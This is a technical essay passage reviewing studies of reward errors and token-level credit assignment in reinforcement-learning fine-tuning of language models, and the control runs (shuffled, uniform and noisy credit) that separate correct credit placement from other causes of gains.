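Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a wrongly low reward can speed up learning. They study errors in the reward for a whole response, in a simplified setting with one prompt, exact gradients and a linear policy.

In the simplest version, a response's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. The logit of a common, mediocre response can therefore grow much faster than that of a rare, excellent one. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, and every other response has a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82. The mediocre response's logit grows at 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.162, about 90 times as fast as the best one's, which grows at 0.001 × 1.82 = 0.0018.

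The policy soon writes the mediocre response almost every time. By then the best response has an advantage of only about 0.2 and an even smaller probability, so progress nearly stops. If the mediocre response wrongly gets −1, the policy learns the best one without this delay. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. The result assumes that learning one response doesn't directly help or hurt another. When the two responses have similar features, the mediocre one may not delay learning the best one.

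They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint, and the other gave 1 only for satisfying both. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one from the partial reward, but it learned both from the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially satisfied the two about equally often, either reward tended to work. In some cases, however, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

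This resembles what Xie and colleagues saw with step rewards, where correct steps in failed solutions were the mediocre option that attracted the policy. An error in token credit helps only if it lowers the reward of a common, mediocre choice without changing the reward of the best one. Faulty attributions have no particular tendency to do that, so these cases don't show that misplaced token credit is usually harmless.

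Shang and colleagues prove a result that carries over to tokens more directly. Reward errors on responses the policy is very unlikely to write have little effect for a limited time, even with exact gradients. In the "Certainly" example, the average push at any probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.001 when p is 0.001 or 0.999. Wrong credit on a nearly certain token, such as the second half of a familiar name, therefore has little effect on that choice, although the update can still affect other text through the network's shared weights.

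Error agreement counts all tokens equally, so it can't distinguish these cases. Evaluators could also report agreement with each token weighted by p(1 − p), which would give the most weight to tokens whose probability under the policy is near 0.5. It isn't known whether this would predict training results better. Shang and colleagues tried a related correction to accuracy for reward models that score whole responses. The correction ignores a wrong ranking if the worse responses all score below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models, corrected accuracy usually predicted the policy's improvement better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

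## Training controls that separate correct placement from other causes of gains

When training replaces one score per response with a number for every token, a policy may improve because the credit fell on the tokens that mattered. The replacement also changes several other things in training, and any of them can raise a benchmark score. To isolate the effect of placement, researchers have to train extra policies that keep those other changes but place the credit differently.

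### What else changes when credit becomes dense

Uneven token weights can make the update larger even when they average one. Suppose a method gives 20 tokens of a 100-token response a weight of 3.4 and the other 80 a weight of 0.4. The weights add up to 100, as they do under uniform credit, but their squares add up to 244 instead of 100. If the tokens' gradients point in unrelated directions, the combined gradient is √(244/100), or about 1.56, times as long. The policy then moves further in each step, much as it would with a higher learning rate.

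The update also depends on fewer tokens. A common measure of the effective number of tokens is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares, which here is 100²/244, or about 41. This concentration helps if the 20 tokens are the important ones, but hurts if the other 80 were necessary for training.

Li and colleagues saw signs of larger updates with their prefix-difference method, RED. On Nectar, a question-answering dataset, their policy moved sharply away from the reference model at the start of training.

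RED also shifts each response's total reward by the prompt's score, which carries no information about individual tokens. Li and colleagues removed this shift by spreading a correction evenly over the tokens, so that the total matched ordinary PPO's. The average test score fell from 3.475 to 2.772. Ordinary PPO scored 1.455, so the correction removed about a third of RED's gain. The two versions scored almost the same on the training prompts (3.345 and 3.339), which suggests that part of the drop may be chance.

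Another possible cause of gains is more stable training. PPO's value network can predict returns more easily when rewards arrive throughout the response, and Chan and colleagues found that its prediction loss was much lower with ABC, their attention-based method. They also trained a small model to write film reviews of different lengths, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. Training with a sparse reward, given only at the end, became less stable as the reviews grew longer. Every dense method stayed stable, including one that spread the score evenly over the tokens. The sparse runs that didn't fail generally did as well on long reviews as on short ones. A higher average for dense rewards can therefore come from fewer failed runs rather than a better policy in each run.

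Spreading a score evenly also changes the incentive for length. If a 20-token response scores 1, each token's reward is 0.05, and the tenth token's reward-to-go is 11 × 0.05 = 0.55. In a 40-token response with the same score, the tenth token's reward-to-go is 31/40, or about 0.78. So a token that leads to a longer response gets more credit for the same positive score, and more blame for the same negative one. If the benchmark's judge tends to score long answers higher, this length incentive alone could raise the win rate.

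Finally, dense credit can use more information from the reward model. Sparse training uses one score per response, whereas SCAR, Cao and colleagues' Shapley method, scores many partial versions of each response. Chan and colleagues tested whether the reward model's information mattered by taking the attention weights from the policy instead of the reward model. On film reviews, the policy's attention did roughly as well as the sparse reward and clearly worse than the reward model's attention. The extra information seems to have helped there, although that doesn't show that it located errors.

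### The runs that separate these causes

| Run | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform credit | Total credit | Every token gets the same amount |
| Shuffled control | Each response's credit values, and so their total and concentration | Which token gets which value |
| Random weights | The typical spread of the weights | No information from the reward model remains in them |
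| Added noise, total preserved | Total credit and part of the placement | Placement gets less accurate as the noise grows |
| Matched update size | The rule that assigns the credit | The policy moves as far per update as in the comparison run |

With PPO, it's easy to choose the wrong uniform run. Spreading the score evenly across tokens gives earlier tokens larger sums, as in the example above. Assigning the whole score to the last token gives every token the same sum if there is no discounting. Researchers who use PPO should run both versions.

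If a control shuffles a response's token weights at random, independently of the text, each position's weight averaged over many shuffles equals the response's average weight. The expected gradient is then the same as under uniform credit with the same total, and only the variance is higher. If the shuffled run ends well below the uniform-credit run, uneven weights themselves hurt training, and the method's gain from placement is larger than its gain over uniform credit.

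If a method beats its shuffled control, the positions of the credit matter, but this doesn't show that the credit falls on errors. A method that gives content words more weight than commas and articles might beat its shuffled version without locating any mistakes. A stricter control would shuffle values only among tokens of similar surprisal, or only within the same third of the response. With human error labels, researchers could also swap the credit on the marked errors with the credit on similar unmarked tokens. If performance didn't fall, the gain didn't depend on finding those errors.

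After a shuffle, a response with one glaring mistake might still have very uneven credit, and therefore a larger update. Random weights drawn independently of the response remove this link between the response's content and the size of its update. They need the same spread as the method's weights, a requirement on which the random-credit run in Li, Kang and colleagues' test of OAR fell short.

Researchers can match update sizes by measuring how far each update moves the policy's probabilities and adjusting the learning rate until the average change is the same across runs. Equal learning rates don't guarantee this, and small adjustments can overshoot. In experiments on tool-using agents for *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026), Zhou, Jiang and colleagues doubled the learning rate of a run that concentrated credit on a few turns. The KL divergence between its final and starting policies was then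 0.60, compared with 0.006 for uniform credit.

Each kind of run needs several seeds. If the win rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% probability takes about nine runs of each kind. Evaluation also adds noise. When Zhou and colleagues evaluated four trained policies a second time on the same tasks, the scores changed by −0.042 to +0.159, while the effects they were studying were only about 0.05. They therefore trained the competing versions in their main comparisons on the same responses, evaluated them in the same batch, and analysed the differences.

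### RED with added noise

In one of these controls, Li and colleagues added random noise to RED's reward for every token except the last, then subtracted the sum of the noise from the last token's reward so that the response's total stayed the same. Even when the noise had the same standard deviation as the response's token rewards, PPO with the noisy rewards beat PPO with the sparse reward on Nectar. They conclude that a redistribution doesn't have to be optimal to produce good results.

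If a policy still improves when its credit is partly random, we can't conclude from the improvement that the credit was accurate.

However, the noisy rewards still contained much of RED's placement. When the noise has the same standard deviation as the original rewards, the noisy rewards have a correlation of 0.71 (1/√2) with the originals. If wrong tokens originally score one standard deviation below right ones on average, and the scores are normally distributed, the within-response AUC falls only from 0.76 to 0.69. The correlation would fall to 0.32 if the noise had three times the standard deviation of the rewards, and to 0.10 if it had ten times. Extending the experiment to those levels would show whether the gain fades as the placement disappears. If the gain didn't fade, the placement was not the cause.

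Independent noise is also a milder error than the faulty weights in the "Certainly" example, because it isn't biased toward any token and so mostly just slows training.

A harder test would add a fixed bonus to every comma and subtract the total from the last token's reward. Li and colleagues' PPO settings give a reward 100 tokens later a weight of 0.95^100, or 0.6%, and rely on the value network to account for the rest. An exact value network would cancel the comma bonus, but with an untrained one, most of it would remain. The experiment would measure how much a systematic error affects the policy before the value network learns to correct it.

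Li and colleagues report no control with evenly spread or shuffled rewards. The rise from 1.455 with PPO to 3.475 with RED could therefore come from reward placement, denser rewards in general, or both.

### DATC, where shuffling removed the gain

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* includes the most informative shuffled control for token credit. The method, DATC, estimates whether the update that GRPO is about to make at each token would raise or lower the reward model's score. It works in four steps:

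1. Compute the gradient of the reward model's score with respect to each token's embedding.
2. Combine this gradient with the policy's probabilities to get g, the direction in which the policy's logits at that position should change to raise the score.
3. Take the dot product of g with k, the direction that makes the sampled token more likely. Call the result d. If d is positive, making the token more likely should raise the score.
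4. Multiply d by the response's advantage A, and give larger weights to tokens with larger values of A × d. The weights are proportional to e^(A × d / τ) and average one, and the method adjusts τ to keep most of them between 0.25 and 4.

For example, suppose a two-token response has A = −1 and τ = 1, and its tokens have d = +0.8 and −0.8. DATC gives them weights of 0.34 and 1.66. GRPO would suppress both tokens equally, but DATC mainly suppresses the second, whose removal should raise the score.

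The researchers trained a lightly fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 2,000 prompts with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They measured win rates against reference answers on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. GPT-4.1 judged the answers on both.

| Credit | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 7.00 | 3.15 | 3.75 |
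| Uniform (GRPO) | 37.39 | 28.49 | 10.87 |
| P2T | 36.40 | 29.68 | 10.96 |
| RED | 13.21 | 22.30 | 6.14 |
| DATC | 49.57 | 39.31 | 13.35 |
| DATC, shuffled | 32.62 | 26.99 | 10.73 |
| DATC, gradient sizes only | 1.53 | 1.23 | −4.02 |

Placement clearly mattered for DATC. Shuffling its weights within each response lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 17 points, to about 5 points below that of GRPO, which gives every token in a response equal credit. With its weights in their original positions, DATC beat GRPO by 12 points. The researchers report a standard deviation only for DATC, 1.12 points over three seeds, but the 17-point gap would be hard to explain by chance even if the shuffled runs varied several times as much.

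The last row shows that a bad placement can be far worse than a random one. For this run, the researchers replaced d with the product of the lengths of g and k, which ignores whether the two directions agree. This product is always positive and tends to be larger for tokens to which the policy gave low probability. DATC still centred it within the response and multiplied it by the advantage, so improbable tokens tended to get high weights in good responses and low weights in bad ones. This pattern, which also appeared in the "Certainly" example, probably explains the collapse, since it pushes the policy toward improbable tokens whether or not they help. Shuffling does much less damage because it breaks the link between the weight and the token.

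P2T also ignores signs without such harm, probably because most of its credit is uniform.

DATC looks for updates that should raise the reward model's score, and the shuffled control shows that its placement is useful for training this policy. But the researchers didn't compare its token weights with error labels. On 100 batches, they also compared DATC's predicted advantage over GRPO with its advantage after a real update of the network's weights. The rank correlation was 0.62, and DATC did better than GRPO in every batch. However, both quantities come from the same gradient estimate, so this comparison doesn't replace editing the tokens and rescoring the response.

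In a human evaluation, seven people compared four anonymous answers to each of 120 new prompts and voted for the best. DATC won 78 prompts, GRPO 20, P2T 18 and RED 4. These votes support DATC's gain over the other methods, but they don't show how much of it comes from placement, because the shuffled version wasn't included.

The shuffled control was also run only on the model on which DATC gained most. On the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 72.80% to 73.66%, a gain well within DATC's standard deviation of 1.59. The two Llama-3.1-8B policies gained 2.9 and 5.5 points. On Qwen3-14B-Base, DATC's responses were shorter than GRPO's by the end of training, so longer answers don't explain the result.

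### Methods that win at home and lose elsewhere

RED beat PPO on Nectar with all three base models in Li and colleagues' experiments, but it scored 24 points below GRPO in the DATC comparison. P2T beat several baselines in Wu and colleagues' paper but tied with GRPO in the DATC comparison.

P2T's result may be close to GRPO's because Wu and colleagues designed P2T for process reward models, whereas the DATC experiments used an ordinary reward model. With so much uniform credit, a result this close isn't surprising anyway.

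*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* doesn't explain how RED's rewards entered GRPO, which makes RED's fall from 37.39 to 13.21 harder to interpret. If the researchers had used each token's reward-to-go, the prefix scores would have cancelled on average, and RED should have roughly matched GRPO. The fall suggests that they used the rewards in a way that doesn't cancel the prefix scores, perhaps by treating each token's reward as its advantage. The result is therefore evidence against one combination of RED and GRPO, but only weak evidence of how accurate the prefix differences were.

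### Tool-using agents, where random turns did as well

In a different setting, Zhou and colleagues found no benefit from placement. Their agent, based on Qwen3-14B, handles requests from shop customers in the benchmark τ²-bench. To exchange an item, it has to find the customer, retrieve the order, look up the replacement and change the database. A program checks the database at the end, and the reward is the share of the required changes that are correct.

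For each seed, every version trained on the same batch of attempts, with a single round of policy updates. One version gave the full advantage to every turn. Another concentrated the credit on the turns where the database moved closer to the required state, and a third assigned that concentrated credit to random turns instead.

| Training | Average score on new attempts | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.522 | 5 |
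| Pass-or-fail reward | 0.484 | 5 |
| Partial reward, uniform credit | 0.563 | 5 |
| Partial reward, credit on progress turns | 0.510 | 5 |
| Partial reward, credit on random turns | 0.513 | 4 |

Giving credit to the progress turns worked no better than giving it to random turns, and both did worse than uniform credit. In 98% of attempts, the progress signal fell on a single turn, usually the one that made the final change to the database, but a successful attempt needed five to eight tool calls. Zhou and colleagues argue that it matters little which turn gets the credit, because any single turn leaves out most of the necessary work.

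The gap between the first two trained versions comes from counting partial success, not from placement. Counting partial success gives the policy something to learn from when every attempt in a group fails. A reward with only three levels scored 0.560, almost as high as the finer one.

The finding that placement didn't matter is much less certain than it appears from the table. On the four seeds they share, random turns scored 0.014 higher than progress turns, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to +0.10. Progress turns could therefore be better by up to 0.07, which is more than the 0.053 by which they trailed uniform credit. Zhou and colleagues call this a null result, not proof that the two are equivalent. A replication on a second benchmark, BFCL V3, used a smaller Qwen model and eight seeds and gave a more precise estimate. Progress and random turns differed by 0.002, with an interval inside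 ±0.031, and both scored about 0.035 below uniform credit.

The versions also differed in total credit, because the uniform version gave every turn the full advantage while the concentrated versions divided one advantage among a few turns. Policies trained on τ²-bench with uniform and progress-turn credit moved about equally far from the starting policy, which is evidence that update size does not explain the results on that benchmark.

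But a later experiment with ToolACE-2-8B, an agent built on Llama 3.1, shows that the total can matter. The experiment used 20 seeds and included a version that divided one advantage evenly over all turns.

| Credit, with one advantage divided among the turns | Difference from uniform credit |
|---|---|
| All turns | −0.033 |
| All tool calls | −0.023 |
| About three random turns | −0.036 |
| About three progress turns | −0.050 |
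| One progress turn | −0.081 |

The random turns did almost exactly as well as an even division of the same total, as expected from the averaging argument for shuffled controls, so nearly all of their deficit came from the smaller total rather than concentration. The single progress turn scored a further 0.048 below the even division. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the narrower coverage, but they didn't test a single random turn on this agent, so the cause could also be that the turn with the most visible progress was a poor choice.

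These experiments can't settle whether placement matters for individual tokens, because every token in a turn gets the same credit. The comparisons also cover only the first policy update, whereas the DATC policies went through 250 rounds of sampling and training. DATC kept the weight of nearly every token above 0.25, whereas credit on a single turn leaves out most of the response. Its weights came from a reward model's gradient, while the progress signal could detect only changes to the database. A look-up that makes a later change possible therefore gets no progress credit, however important it is.

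### Attention-based credit and the evenly spread reward

ABC's results vary even more between papers. In Li and colleagues' experiments on Nectar with a Llama 7B model, ABC scored −0.428, while PPO with the sparse reward scored 1.455. With Llama 3 8B, ABC scored 2.482 and the sparse reward scored 3.965. But in Chan and colleagues' own experiments, ABC beat the sparse reward on all three tasks.

Chan and colleagues (ABC) and Cao and colleagues (SCAR) both included a run that spread the score evenly across the response, which shows how much of a gain depends on where the score is placed. Both evaluated their results with the same reward models they trained against. They used different measures (average reward during training for ABC, test reward after training for SCAR), so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

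| Task and experiments | Sparse | Spread evenly | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ABC | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Film reviews, SCAR | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries, ABC | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Summaries, SCAR | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue, ABC | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Dialogue, SCAR | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

In Chan and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the even spread accounts for 0.66 of ABC's 0.77-point gain, or 86%, without any information about which tokens matter. A model acting as judge preferred ABC's answers to those from the sparse reward 69% of the time, but the comparison didn't include the policy trained with the even spread, which might have won almost as often. On film reviews, the even spread did worse than the sparse reward and ABC did better, so a denser reward alone can't explain ABC's gain there.

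SCAR beat the even spread by 1.1 to 2.7 points. This is better evidence that its placement helps than a win over the sparse reward would be, but the gain could also come from giving rewards at the ends of phrases or sentences, or from using many more reward-model scores. Randomly reassigning each response's Shapley values to different phrases would control for both. Cao and colleagues didn't run this control. They also left the even spread out of their comparisons judged by a model, where SCAR beat the sparse reward 61% of the time on summaries and 56% on dialogue.

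On film reviews, the sparse reward did better than the even spread in the ABC experiments and worse in the SCAR experiments, and on dialogue the results were the opposite. Cao and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' code for both tasks, with the same kinds of policy and reward model. On film reviews, the sparse result in the SCAR experiments varied by 0.86 over five seeds, so a few failed runs could explain the reversal. On dialogue, the reported variation was close to zero, so the reversal must have another cause, such as the training settings or the different measures. Neither method involves any attempt to locate important tokens. If their order can change this easily, a difference of similar size between two attribution rules on one dataset isn't good evidence about placement.

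### Explaining a poor score by credit that nobody measured

Li and colleagues suggest that ABC failed on Nectar because attention weights may not fully capture the reward model's true credit, and so misguide the policy. This may be right, but they didn't measure how well the weights matched the reward model, so their only evidence of bad credit is the poor score it is supposed to explain.

Judging attributions by training results leads to contradictory conclusions in other cases too. Attention weights would be considered accurate because ABC succeeded on film reviews, but inaccurate because it failed on Nectar. Similarly, RED's prefix differences would be considered accurate in Li and colleagues' experiments but inaccurate in the DATC comparison.

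The Nectar result has other possible explanations. The Llama 7B policy started with an average score of −1.845, so at first ABC would have given most responses a negative reward on every token. Negative rewards can't fully explain the result, because the Llama 3 policy started at 2.513 and ABC still left it slightly lower, at 2.482. Long responses could also make any reward spread across tokens less effective if the value network learns slowly. Li and colleagues could have checked this by spreading the score evenly on Nectar. If that run had also finished below PPO, the attention weights would not be needed to explain ABC's failure.

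Researchers could test the explanation before training by running the editing test of faithfulness on 100 of the starting policy's responses from Nectar and 100 film reviews. If the attention weights had a correlation of 0.5 with the sizes of the score changes on the reviews but 0.05 on Nectar, that would support the explanation. If the correlations were about the same, ABC's failure on Nectar would need a different explanation.
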